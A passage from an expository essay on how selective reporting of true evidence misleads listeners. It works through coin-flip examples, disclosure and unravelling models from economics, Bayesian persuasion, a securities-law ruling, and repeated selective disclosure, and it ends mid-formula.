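The 2¹⁰ is the naive listener's factor of 1,024, and the e⁻¹⁰ is the penalty for the extra heads that a heads-biased coin should have produced. A listener who started at even odds now gives heads bias a probability of about 4%. A listener who knew there were exactly 30 flips would give it 0.1%, so not knowing the number makes the listener somewhat less confident but doesn't reverse the conclusion.

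A wrong guess about the number of flips can reverse the listener's conclusion. If the expected number of flips is N, the ratio for k heads is 2ᵏ × e^(−N/3), which favours heads bias once the heads exceed about 48% of N. A listener who thinks the average was 15 flips, when the speaker really had 30, will calculate from ten heads that the odds are 6.9 to 1 for heads bias. That listener will be 87% sure of a falsehood, despite knowing that the speaker reports only heads. A speaker can therefore benefit from making the search look small.

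If the listener has no idea how many flips to expect, and considers 10 to 20 as likely as 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and so on, the ratio approaches 1 as the range of expected flips widens. The report then tells the listener almost nothing about the coin, because ten heads could be most of a short run or a small part of a long one.

### Not knowing whether to trust the speaker

More often, the listener is unsure whether the speaker is being selective. Suppose a coin was flipped 30 times and the speaker reports ten heads and no tails. An impartial speaker would have picked ten flips in advance and reported them however they landed, while a selective one would have reported all the heads and left out the tails. The listener has to average over both possibilities, weighting each by how much they trusted the speaker beforehand.

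| Trust that the speaker is impartial | Likelihood ratio for heads bias | Resulting probability of heads bias | Resulting probability that the speaker is selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 11 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 102 | 99% | 0.9% |

If the listener trusted the speaker completely, the likelihood ratio favoring a heads-biased coin would be 1,024. One chance in a thousand of selection cuts that ratio by a factor of ten, and one chance in ten reduces it to about 1. An impartial speaker would rarely have ten heads out of ten to report, even from a heads-biased coin, and would have them only once in 59,049 tries from a tails-biased one. A selective speaker with a tails-biased coin will report exactly ten heads 15% of the time. Overall, a selective speaker is almost nine times as likely as an impartial one to give this report, so hearing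 it should make the listener more suspicious of selection.

More evidence of the same kind can backfire. If the trust is 0.99 and the speaker reports 20 heads from 60 flips instead of 10 from 30, the ratio falls from 11 to 0.27.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds this pattern in police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, it assumes that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It also assumes that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95% certain. If only one line-up in 10,000 is that bad, confidence in guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

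They connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him. By their line-up figures, guilt would be hardly more likely than innocence if 23 witnesses were unanimous. The Talmud, however, justifies the rule on procedural grounds, since the court had to put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding something for the defence.

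A careful manipulator therefore leaves in some contrary facts. Suppose the selective speaker reports ten heads and five tails whenever the 30 flips allow it, while the impartial speaker reports 15 flips picked in advance. At the four levels of trust in the table, the ratios for heads bias become 2.1, 4.6, 18 and 30. Including the five tails lowers the ratio only for the most trusting listener and raises it for the other three.

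The mixed report also helps the manipulator by hiding the number of tails. If the speaker reported every head, anyone who knew how many flips there were could work out that number. With the mixed report, even a listener who is sure that the speaker is selective gets a ratio of about 1.7 in favour of heads bias, because a heads-biased coin is more likely to produce the flips the report needs.

### A ceiling on false certainty

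So far the aware listener has done well in some cases and badly in others. The universal bound, which limits how often complete data can mislead, also limits how often a speaker can make this listener certain of a falsehood, and the proof is short.

Call the false hypothesis F and the true one T, and let p be the listener's prior probability for F. For belief in F to reach some level c, the posterior odds have to reach c/(1 − c). The likelihood ratio must therefore reach

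k = [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p]

Now take every possible sequence of reports that ends at the moment when the listener's belief in F first reaches c. Each of these sequences is at least k times as probable under F as under T. No two of them can happen together, since each stops at the first crossing, so their probabilities under F add up to at most 1. Their probabilities under T therefore add up to at most 1/k. That sum is the chance, given the truth, that the listener ever reaches belief c in the falsehood:

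chance of ever reaching c ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − c)/c]

A listener who starts at even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, and at most a 1 in 999 chance of ever becoming 99.9% sure. For a listener who starts by giving the falsehood a 10% probability, the chance of ever becoming 99% sure is at most 1 in 891.

In *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, Fowlie (2021) gives essentially this argument for experimental data, following D. Kerridge's 1963 proof. The argument also applies to a speaker's report, because the report is itself data, provided that the listener assigns it the right probabilities. As with complete data, the stopping rule makes no difference. Even a speaker who plans to keep talking until the listener believes the falsehood will most likely never succeed.

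Betting makes this more intuitive. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) treats likelihood ratios as winnings. Suppose someone starts with one dollar and keeps betting all their money on F, at odds that would be fair if T is true. The number of dollars they have always equals the likelihood ratio. If T is true, the game is fair, so their chance of turning one dollar into 99 is at most 1 in 99.

The true chance is often lower than the ceiling. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) examines why, and one cause is overshoot, when the evidence jumps past the threshold. For a listener who watches every flip of a tails-biased coin, the ratio changes by factors of two, so its first value above 99 is 128. The chance of reaching 128 is 1 in 128, even if the flipping never stops.

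The proof assumes that the listener initially gave the truth some probability, and that the probabilities they assign to the reports under T match the speaker's actual behavior. It also assumes that the listener can work out those probabilities, which real reasoners often can't. The speaker doesn't have to be truthful, since the same limit applies to a liar whose habits the listener knows. The listener can even be wrong about what the speaker would have said if F had been true, because the proof requires only that the probabilities they assign to the reports under F add up to no more than 1.

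The ceiling doesn't guarantee that a listener learns anything. The seller of the car in the opening example could almost always find one good cold start to mention, so a buyer aware of the selection stays at 50% whether the starter is good or bad.

A subtler weakness is that the limit can be an average. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) makes this point about experiments that compare two versions of a product. When there is some effect, the limit on the rate of wrongly concluding that there is none holds on average over the effects the experimenter thought possible. The error rate for a very small effect can exceed the limit.

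The same goes for speakers. Suppose the listener whose trust was 0.999 meets a selective speaker, and the coin is tails-biased. There is a 15% chance that the speaker reports exactly ten heads, which leaves the listener 99% sure of heads bias. That chance is far above the ceiling of 1 in 99. It doesn't break the theorem, because the listener expected only one speaker in a thousand to be selective, and the average over all thousand stays below the ceiling. In general, if the listener gave the speaker's actual rule a probability w, the ceiling for that speaker is the ordinary one divided by w. At w = 0.001 the ceiling is above 1, so it offers no protection. At w = 0.5 it is 2 in 99, which is nearly as good as knowing the rule. A suspicious listener can therefore be well protected without being sure of the speaker's rule, as long as they give it a substantial probability.

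### Throwing out too much

A listener who suspects selection may decide to ignore anyone with an interest in the outcome. Yudkowsky warns against this, because "that argument was filtered" can be used to dismiss any unwelcome argument. He imagines a salesman selling a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The salesman points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Yudkowsky says that a listener who finds this annoying probably knows the case already and has heard the best arguments for their own side. That listener has no reason to suppose that the salesman is hiding more facts that support their side, so the blue stamp still counts as evidence. This is right for someone who does know the rest of the evidence, like the listener with all 30 flips. But annoyance seems a poor test of whether they know it, since people also get angry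 about subjects on which they have heard only their own side.

A stranger to the case shouldn't ignore the salesman either. A one-sided case is stronger evidence the harder it would have been to make if its conclusion were false. In the example of the 30 flips, suppose the speaker will show ten heads whenever there are ten to show. A heads-biased coin practically always provides them, and a tails-biased coin does so 57% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.8, which is weak evidence but should still raise a listener's belief that the coin is heads-biased from 50% to 64%. If the speaker had set out to show 15 heads and managed it, the ratio would be about 23, because a tails-biased coin gives that many in only 4% of runs. The listener should then be at 96%, but one who dismissed the report as advocacy would stay at 50%.

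A weak case from a motivated speaker is also informative, often more so than a strong one. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes, and after that they know it is solid. In the coin example, a heads-biased coin gives fewer than ten heads in 30 flips about once in 23,000 runs, while a tails-biased coin does so 43% of the time. If a speaker who wants to show ten heads can't find them among 30 flips, the odds against heads bias are nearly 10,000 to 1.

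## When silence gives a speaker away

If a weak case counts against a speaker who wants to persuade, silence can count against them even more. A buyer who knows that a seller could prove a car is good should wonder why the seller hasn't. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that under certain conditions this suspicion leaves the seller unable to hide anything, an argument economists call unravelling. Sellers do hide things, so at least one of the conditions must often fail, and what the buyer ends up believing depends on which one fails.

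### Five sellers and a mechanic's report

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000. The seller has a mechanic's report that gives the true value. This is hard evidence, meaning the seller can show or withhold it but can't forge it. The buyer can't judge the car and will pay what it is worth on average, given what the seller has shown. The seller wants the highest price.

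If every seller hid their report, each would get the overall average of $3,000. But the sellers with the two best cars would get more by showing their reports, and once they do, the average among the silent sellers falls.

| Value of the cars whose sellers are still silent | Price for a silent seller | Who gains by showing the report |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $5,000 | $3,000 | Sellers with $4,000 and $5,000 cars |
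| $1,000 to $3,000 | $2,000 | Seller with a $3,000 car |
| $1,000 and $2,000 | $1,500 | Seller with a $2,000 car |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | Nobody |

A buyer who thinks these rounds through in advance offers any silent seller $1,000 from the start, so every seller with a better car shows the report. As *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) puts it, "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation".

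Vague truths don't help the seller either. A seller with a $3,000 car could truthfully say it is worth at least $3,000, and a naive buyer would pay $4,000, the average of the three values that fit. An aware buyer reasons that the owner of a $4,000 car would have said "at least $4,000", so he pays $3,000.

An aware buyer in this game avoids false certainty and also learns the exact value of every car. This requires the buyer to know that the report exists and which way the seller wants to push the price. Showing the report must also cost nothing, enough buyers must draw the inference from silence, and the price must respond to every change in what they believe.

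### When there may be no evidence to show

In a model Ronald Dye published in 1985, some sellers have no report and can't prove it. A seller with a bad report can then pretend to have none.

Suppose that cars are worth anything from $0 to $6,000, with every value equally likely, so the average is $3,000. Of 400 sellers, 100 have no report. Each of the other 300 will show their report if the car is worth more than the price a silent seller would get. That price is $2,000, so the 100 sellers whose reports give a lower value keep quiet. Their cars are worth $1,000 on average, and the 100 cars without reports are worth $3,000 on average. The average across both groups is therefore $2,000, which matches the price silent sellers get.

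*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives the general condition for the cutoff. When showing evidence is free, the condition is that the two groups of silent sellers balance around the cutoff. In the example, the cars without reports are worth an average of $1,000 more than the cutoff, and the cars whose reports are withheld are worth an average of $1,000 less. Each group has 100 sellers, so the differences cancel out.

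If values are spread evenly from zero upwards, this condition implies that the share of sellers who stay silent is the square root of the share who have no report. When a quarter have no report, half stay silent. When only one in a hundred has no report, one in ten stays silent, and nine-tenths of those silent sellers are hiding a report. A few sellers who have no report can therefore make it possible for many others to hide theirs.

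The buyer still treats silence as bad news. Before hearing from the seller, the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that the car is worth more than $3,000. After silence, the chance falls to 25%, because only sellers without reports could have such a car, and half of them do. If the car is in fact worthless, the buyer's estimate is now closer to the truth but still too high, and the seller gains $2,000 because the buyer doesn't know this. An honest seller with a $5,000 car and no report loses $3,000, since that car also sells for $2,000.

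The equilibrium price is the lowest that any consistent belief about which reports sellers hide could justify. A buyer who thought that sellers hid only reports below $1,000 would value a silent seller's car at about $2,170, and one who put the cutoff at $3,000 would value it at $2,100. No cutoff gives a value below the equilibrium price of $2,000. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) calls the equivalent result for companies the Minimum Principle, under which the market values a silent firm at the lowest level consistent with what investors know and believe.

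### When showing the evidence is costly

Now suppose that every seller has a report, but showing it costs $500. A seller whose car is worth $1,000 would be left with $500 after paying to prove it. If everyone with a worse car stays silent, the average silent seller's car is worth $500, so the owner of the $1,000 car does equally well whether or not they show the report, and unravelling stops there. A buyer who knows the cost can be sure that a silent seller's car is worth less than $1,000, but can't tell how much less.

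Bertomeu and colleagues show that disclosure costs are not always enough to stop unravelling, though economists have often said they are. A seller will pay to prove a car's value if it exceeds the average value of silent sellers' cars by at least the cost of proving it. With used cars this gap shrinks towards the bottom of the range, because no car is worth less than nothing. A company's hidden losses may have no such limit. Suppose that among companies whose losses exceed any given amount, the average loss is $1 million larger than that amount. However far the unravelling has gone, the silent company with the smallest loss would gain $1 million by proving it, so a cost of $500,000 will never stop the unravelling.

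The same paper treats Dye's model and the cost model as versions of one problem, in which only the speaker knows what disclosure would cost. A seller with no report is like one whose cost is infinite. Real costs probably fall between these cases and vary from one company to another, for example when disclosure would give competitors useful information. The researchers fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that the costs were high on average and varied widely. This would help explain why managers volunteer a good deal of bad news, which they wouldn't do if there were a single known cost. It also means investors can't tell whether a quiet company has bad news or a cost they don't know about.

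### When the buyer misreads the silence

In the game with five cars, a naive buyer learns nothing from a seller's silence and still offers $3,000. Suppose that 60% of buyers are naive, that the seller can't tell which ones, and that showing the report is free again. If the sellers with $1,000 and $2,000 cars stay silent, naive buyers offer them $3,000 and aware buyers offer $1,500. The average offer is $2,400, so the owner of the $2,000 car keeps quiet. Naive buyers who deal with silent sellers pay twice the cars' average value.

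If only 25% are naive, a seller who stays silent gets an average of $1,875, so the owner of the $2,000 car shows the report. Naive buyers then overpay only for the worst car. Aware buyers therefore partly protect naive ones, as long as sellers can't tell them apart. A seller who could aim different messages at different people would show the report only to the aware buyers. The proportion of naive buyers therefore matters a great deal, and economists have tried to measure it in the laboratory.

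Even a sophisticated listener needs to know what the speaker would want to hide. Gieczewski and Titova imagine a centrist politician who learns whether the country needs a left-wing or a right-wing government and can prove it to a voter. The voter gets a payoff of 1 from electing the challenger the country needs, 0 from electing the other challenger, and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If the politician stays silent and the voter still thinks the two answers are equally likely, the incumbent wins. If the politician reveals the answer, the voter elects the matching challenger.

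The voter can't assume the worst from silence, because the politician has the same reason to hide both answers. If the voter took silence to mean "left", a politician who knew that the answer was "right" would lose whether they revealed it or not, so full revelation is possible in principle. But Gieczewski and Titova argue that this reading of silence is arbitrary. The politician could announce that they gain by saying nothing whatever the truth is, and the voter would have no reason to disbelieve it. Gieczewski and Titova would therefore expect the politician to keep quiet and the voter to learn nothing.

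### When the buyer can only say yes or no

Unravelling begins because the seller of the best car can get a better price by proving its value. Suppose instead that the price is fixed at $2,500 and the buyer can only buy or walk away. If all five sellers stay silent, the car is worth $3,000 on average, so the buyer takes it, even knowing that two of the five cars are worth less than the price. The owner of the $5,000 car makes the sale anyway and gains nothing by showing the report. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that when there are only two possible actions, sellers with good products may not mind being grouped with sellers of worse ones.

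Another outcome is also stable. If buyers refused every silent seller, the owners of the three best cars would show their reports and the other two wouldn't sell. Buyers would be better off, but a single buyer facing five silent sellers gains nothing by refusing them all.

Titova and Zhang retell the best-known example of persuasion with two actions, a courtroom story from a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without more information, the judge would acquit everyone.

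Before learning anything about the defendant, the prosecutor publicly commits to an investigation and to reporting whatever it finds. Out of every 100 defendants, the investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, and so believes an implicated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough to convict. The prosecutor wins 60% of cases even though only 30% of defendants are guilty.

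No investigation could lead to convictions in more than 60% of cases. Under a rule called Bayes-plausibility, the later beliefs of a listener who reasons correctly must average to the starting belief. The judge's belief in guilt ends at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages to 30%. Because the judge must be at least 50% sure to convict, any more convictions would raise the average above 30%.

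If the judge required a 95% probability of guilt, the prosecutor could win at most 30/95, or about 32%, of cases, and fewer than two in every 100 defendants would be wrongly convicted. The prosecutor wins so often at the lower standard because the judge will convict when guilt is only as likely as innocence.

### Why the prosecutor has to commit

The prosecutor never withholds a result. The investigation's design limits what anyone will learn, and the judge sees both the design and the outcome. A prosecutor who knew the truth and could choose afterwards what to say would not stick to the plan, because it lets 40 innocent defendants go free when the message that convicted the other 30 innocent defendants would convict them too. But if the prosecutor used that message every time, the judge would learn nothing from it and would acquit. The prosecutor's best option would then be to prove guilt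 whenever the defendant was guilty. The judge would infer innocence from silence, and the conviction rate would fall to 30%.

That result holds only when the prosecutor has nothing to reveal except guilt or innocence. Suppose each file also shows where the defendant was, and that all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones were near the crime scene. The full file would settle each case, but the prosecutor shows the judge only that the defendant was nearby. This is true of 60 defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor can't truthfully place the other 40 near the scene, and the judge acquits them.

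A prosecutor who follows this plan has no reason to abandon it after learning the truth. Showing the rest of the file would bring no extra convictions if the defendant is guilty, and would lose the case if the defendant is innocent. Selective omission therefore achieves the same 60% as committing in advance. Titova and Zhang prove that when the listener has two actions to choose from and the range of possible facts is fine enough, a speaker who can only withhold can always do as well as one who commits.

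### Choosing which fact to show

A listener may require some evidence but let the speaker choose it. Antić and Chakraborty (2024), in *Selected Facts*, analyze a small example, which we can describe as a car sale. The engine scores 0, 1 or 2 and the body scores 0 or 1, with all six combinations equally likely. The buyer wants the car if the total is at least 2, and the seller wants to sell it if the total is at least 1. The seller must show one of the two scores.

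| Engine | Body | Would an informed buyer want it? | Score the seller shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes | Body 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | Body 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Engine 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | Engine 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Yes | Engine 2 |
| 0 | 0 | No | Engine 0, with no attempt to sell |

A buyer who sees either a body score of 1 or an engine score of 1 knows the car is equally likely to be good or bad. If the buyer minds missing a good car as much as buying a bad one, even odds are enough reason to buy. The seller sells all five cars, though an informed buyer would want only three.

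The method is to match each bad car with a different good car that shares a fact with it. Antić and Chakraborty use Hall's marriage theorem, proved in 1935, to show when this is possible. When all the cars are equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, every group of bad cars must share facts with at least as many good ones. More variety among the available facts makes the matches easier to find, while requiring the seller to show more facts at once makes them harder to find.

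The buyer can decide beforehand which score the seller must show. If it is always the engine score, a car with an engine score of 0 and a body score of 1 can no longer be mistaken for a good one, and the buyer makes one mistake in six instead of two. Antić and Chakraborty show that in problems of this form, where a speaker must reveal a set number of aspects, the listener does best by choosing all of those aspects in advance.

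Their 2022 draft describes a similar idea from Fishman and Hagerty, who studied a speaker who has several pieces of good or bad news but can reveal only one. The listener can put the possible facts in an arbitrary order, which both sides must know, and assume that everything before the one revealed was unfavourable. If a job applicant shows the third of five references, the employer then concludes that the first two were bad.

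A poor choice of required evidence can help the speaker, who can supply it and still mislead. In 1945, reports reached the United States that people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were suffering lingering illness from the atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the bombs, ordered Geiger counter surveys, which found negligible fallout at ground zero. The readings were real, so a reader who asked for measurements would have received them. Press coverage of the illness declined. But Antić and Chakraborty (2022) note that the likely cause was gamma radiation, which the surveys weren't designed to detect, and that historians believe Groves knew this.

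In one of the draft's models, where the speaker can't commit to a policy in advance, the speaker sometimes holds back their strongest fact. The listener therefore can't assume that the fact shown is the best one the speaker has, and must allow for the possibility that the speaker's case is better than it looks.

### Who pays for the suspicion

With large datasets, much of the harm from selective omission falls on honest speakers. Gao treats Dye's model as the special case in which a speaker has at most one piece of data, and asks what happens when the speaker has a lot of data. Suppose researchers have either 15 or 30 coin flips and always get the average result. A speaker who reports ten heads and five tails from 30 flips of a tails-biased coin then gives the same report as an honest researcher with 15 flips of a heads-biased coin.

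If the two coins and the two sizes are equally likely, a listener who sees ten heads and five tails can't tell these researchers apart, and gives heads bias a probability of 50%. The researcher who dropped the tails gains, because full disclosure would have brought the figure close to zero, while the one with the small dataset loses despite reporting everything. A researcher with 30 flips of a heads-biased coin avoids suspicion by showing 20 heads and ten tails, which no other researcher could show. Gao finds that, in general, omission benefits people with a lot of data and a bad case at the expense of those with little data and a good case.

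Being free to withhold results can also hurt a speaker. Dai and colleagues consider a speaker who runs a public experiment and can then run more in private, choosing which of the private results to reveal. In their example, the speaker gets 0 if the listener gives the good outcome a probability below 1/3, 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 3 if it is higher. The speaker could be a drug company, and the listener a doctor who prescribes none of its drug, a moderate amount or a lot.

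Suppose that doctors initially think there is a 1/6 chance that the drug is good. If the company could promise to run only one trial, it would design the trial to raise their belief to exactly 1/3, which Bayes-plausibility allows half the time. But once the doctors are at 1/3, the company would like to run a conclusive second trial in secret and publish it only if the drug is good. If doctors think this is possible, they will take the absence of a published second trial as a bad sign, fall below 1/3 and stop prescribing.

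If there is a 50% chance that the company can run a secret trial, the first trial has to raise doctors' confidence to 1/2 so that it is still 1/3 after they hear nothing more. The first trial can do this at most a third of the time. The company would be better off if it could give up its freedom to hide results, which is one argument for registering trials in advance. It would also avoid the problem if doctors knew exactly how many extra trials it could run, because it could then run that many uninformative ones and publish them all to prove it was hiding nothing.

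### Setting speakers against each other

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between speakers will bring out what one of them omits. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows the relevant issues and the speakers' motives, because unravelling already brings out the facts. For other listeners, competition is not generally enough, though it can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the key condition is that, whatever the truth is, some speaker wants it known.

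Strong competition doesn't guarantee that a rival will reveal a hidden fact. Two dealers who sell the same model of car may compete for every customer, but neither wants to announce that the model's starter tends to fail. A maker of a different model would be glad to announce it, but may not have the repair records. As with the coin, a rival helps only if they know the hidden fact and want to reveal it.

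*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows why, when speakers' interests are directly opposed and each can reveal the truth, neither can do better than if everything came out. Each speaker can get the payoff from full disclosure by revealing everything. One speaker's gain is the other's loss, so neither can get more than that without pushing the other below it. If a defence lawyer can also commission a conclusive investigation, the prosecutor's conviction rate drops from 60% to 30%, though a lawyer who doesn't know that an alibi witness exists can't cause this drop.

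### Making facts easier to check

When there is only one listener, easier fact-checking can make that person harder to mislead. Suppose that, for the judge in the prosecutor example, finding out the truth is 20% as bad as giving a wrong verdict. A judge who was only 50% sure of guilt would check. To avoid this, the prosecutor has to make the judge 80% sure, at which point the risk of a wrong verdict is too small to justify checking. The conviction rate falls from 60% to 37.5%, and the share of convicted defendants who are innocent falls from half to a fifth.

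A large audience can respond differently, because some people will check and others won't. For example, a campaign group might commission a public inquiry into whether a minister took bribes. People start out 30% sure that the minister did, and will demand a resignation if they reach 50%. Half of them can check the truth, but they consider the effort 40% as bad as being wrong. The group's best plan is an inquiry that makes people 60% sure whenever it implicates the minister, so that nobody checks. Such an inquiry can implicate the minister half the time, and in 20% of all cases people wrongly demand a resignation.

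Now suppose the cost of checking falls to 20%. To stop people from checking, the group would have to make them 80% sure, which it could do only 37.5% of the time. It does better to give up on those who check and commission a vaguer inquiry that makes everyone 50% sure 60% of the time. People who can't check are now wrong 30% of the time, up from 20%. Those who can check are better off, but if we count what they spend on checking, the public as a whole does slightly worse than before.

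Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, argue that this kind of effect is likely with a mass audience whose members differ in how easily they can check claims. Bold claims invite scrutiny, so the speaker blurs the message when checking becomes easier. But if the speaker can only show proof or stay silent, they find that the overall effect on public information could go either way. They also predict that a government that can no longer persuade people will turn to fabrication, such as fake online support, and then to repression. Fact-checking could therefore lead some speakers to stop limiting themselves to true statements.

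### Requiring speakers to disclose

The law can also require disclosure, but it may treat silence more leniently than a misleading statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, investors argued that a company had violated a securities regulation, Item 303, by not disclosing how much of its subsidiary's storage business depended on No. 6 fuel oil. In April 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that such a violation does not, on its own, let private investors sue under the main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b). They can sue under that rule only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

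The rule therefore covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* notes that the Court contrasted it with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which does make companies liable for leaving required facts out of the documents they file to offer securities to the public. The government regulator can still enforce Item 303. According to Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split*, the Court declined to say what counts as a "statement made" or when a half-truth is misleading, so it remains unclear how much a company can say before its omissions expose it to private lawsuits.

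A company worried about such lawsuits may decide to say less. Whether this harms investors depends on what they infer from silence, which depends in turn on whether the company has a duty to disclose bad news. An aware investor treats silence as a bad sign unless the company has that duty, in which case silence suggests that there was nothing to report.

Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a serious problem, and the law gets 18 of them to admit it. The other two stay silent, as do the 80 sound companies. An investor who knows these figures is 97.6% sure that any silent company is sound, and is right about 80 of the 82. But the two companies that broke the law have made the investor almost certain of a falsehood without saying anything. If no company disclosed anything, the investor would give each an 80% chance of being sound. The law has exposed most of the companies with problems, but it has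 also made silence more valuable to the few that break it.

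## Withholding evidence over many rounds

A speaker with an interest in the outcome can prevent a listener from ever learning the truth by choosing which true evidence to report, even if the speaker must keep reporting forever. If each piece of evidence were a fair sample, the law of large numbers would guarantee that the listener eventually learned the truth.

*Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2026) analyses a simple case of this. Suppose a company knows whether it is sound or failing. In each round it receives two independent signals about its health, each of which is good with probability φ if the company is sound and 1 − φ if it is failing. It must publish exactly one of the two signals and can't forge one.

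### How a naive listener fares

Bird and Frug consider only listeners who allow for the selection, but their setup can also be used to calculate what happens to a naive one. A failing company that publishes a good signal whenever it can will publish a bad one only if both signals are bad. This has probability φ², so the company publishes a good signal with probability 1 − φ². If each signal is right 60% of the time, the company publishes a good signal in 64% of rounds.

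The naive listener takes each published signal for a random one. A good signal multiplies the odds that the company is sound by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which is 0.585 bits, and a bad signal divides them by the same amount. The average movement per round is therefore:

(0.64 − 0.36) × 0.585 ≈ 0.16 bits towards the falsehood

The listener starts at even odds and reaches odds of 985 to 1, or about 99.9% certainty, once good reports outnumber bad ones by 17. This takes about 61 rounds on average, and further rounds only make the listener more certain.

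Having to publish something every round slows the company down. If it could stay silent, it would need only about 43 signals to collect 17 good ones, but here it uses 122. When signals are more accurate, the rule can prevent the company from misleading the listener. At φ = 0.8, a failing company can publish a good signal in only 36% of rounds, so the naive listener moves 0.56 bits a round towards the truth. If the company could stay silent, it could still provide ten bits of evidence for the falsehood from about 25 such signals.

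The boundary is at φ = 1/√2, or about 0.707, where φ² = 1/2 and a failing company can publish good signals exactly half the time. Below that accuracy, endless true evidence can make a naive listener certain of a falsehood, while above it even a naive listener learns the truth.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to Bayesian beliefs as data accumulate under a wrong model. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that, under certain conditions, belief concentrates on the available hypothesis closest to the process that produced the data. At φ = 0.6, the naive listener expects 60% good reports from a sound company and 40% from a failing one. The actual figure is 64%, which fits a sound company much better.

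The listener could notice that 64% is a little too high, but it would take about 2,050 rounds to get ten bits of evidence that the rate is 64% rather than 60%. The company can also remove this clue. If it publishes the good signal from only 11 out of every 12 mixed pairs, exactly 60% of its reports will be good. The reports will look like a fair sample from a sound company, and the naive listener will still become 99.9% sure that the company is sound after about 85 rounds.

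### More signals to choose from

If the company receives m signals each round and publishes one, it has to publish a bad signal only when all m are bad. The boundary becomes φ^m = 1/2, so a speaker with enough signals to choose from can mislead a naive listener however accurate each signal is, as long as signals are sometimes wrong.

| Accuracy of each signal | Fewest signals per round that let a failing company mislead | Share of its reports that can be good |
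|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 64% |
| 80% | 4 | 59% |
| 90% | 7 | 52% |
| 95% | 14 | 51% |

Halving the error rate from 10% to 5% only doubles the number of signals the company needs. Restricting the company's choice of signals can be more effective. At 80% accuracy, a company choosing among three signals can make only 48.8% of its reports good, so a regulator who cut the choice from four signals to three would let the naive listener learn the truth, though slowly. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, similarly conclude from a different model that limiting what a speaker may choose to show can make disclosures more informative.

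Giving the speaker more evidence to choose from doesn't always hurt a listener who knows the evidence is selected. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, model a speaker who sees the colour of an urn and some balls drawn from it, and who wants the listener to think the urn is red. The urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball has a letter from A to D, and 45% of the balls in the red urn are As, compared with 10% in the yellow one. The speaker may show up to three balls and picks the ones that best support red. The listener knows how many balls were drawn.

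The correlation between the urn's colour and the listener's belief measures how much the listener learns. In theory, it is 0.70 when the speaker has only three balls, rises to 0.85 with ten, and falls to 0.24 with fifty. With ten balls, a speaker with the red urn has three As to show 90% of the time, and one with the yellow urn only 7% of the time, so failing to show three As is strong evidence that the urn is yellow. With fifty balls, even the yellow urn provides three As 89% of the time. Farina and colleagues prove that if the number of signals shown is fixed, the amount the listener learns eventually falls to zero as the number available grows.

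That result is about a single exchange. Over many rounds, an aware listener can add up small amounts of information and so will eventually catch a speaker who always shows the best evidence.

### Keeping an aware listener in the dark

Suppose again that there are two signals and φ = 0.6. If companies always publish a good signal when they can, a sound company publishes one in 84% of rounds and a failing company in 64%. An aware listener who knows this multiplies the odds of "sound" by only 1.31 after a good report and divides them by 2.25 after a bad one. When the company is failing, this listener moves on average about 0.17 bits a round towards the truth, while the same reports move the naive listener 0.16 bits towards the falsehood.

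When the company has more signals, the aware listener still learns, but more slowly. With two signals a round, the listener needs about 59 rounds to gain ten bits of evidence that the company is failing. With ten, it takes about 370 rounds, because both kinds of company can then nearly always publish a good signal.

To stop the learning completely, sound and failing companies must publish good signals equally often. Bird and Frug's "keeping in the dark" condition identifies when they can. A sound company that publishes bad signals whenever possible still has to publish a good one when both are good. The smallest share of good reports it can produce must be no larger than the largest share a failing company can produce:

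(chance of a good signal if sound)² ≤ 1 − (chance of a bad signal if failing)²

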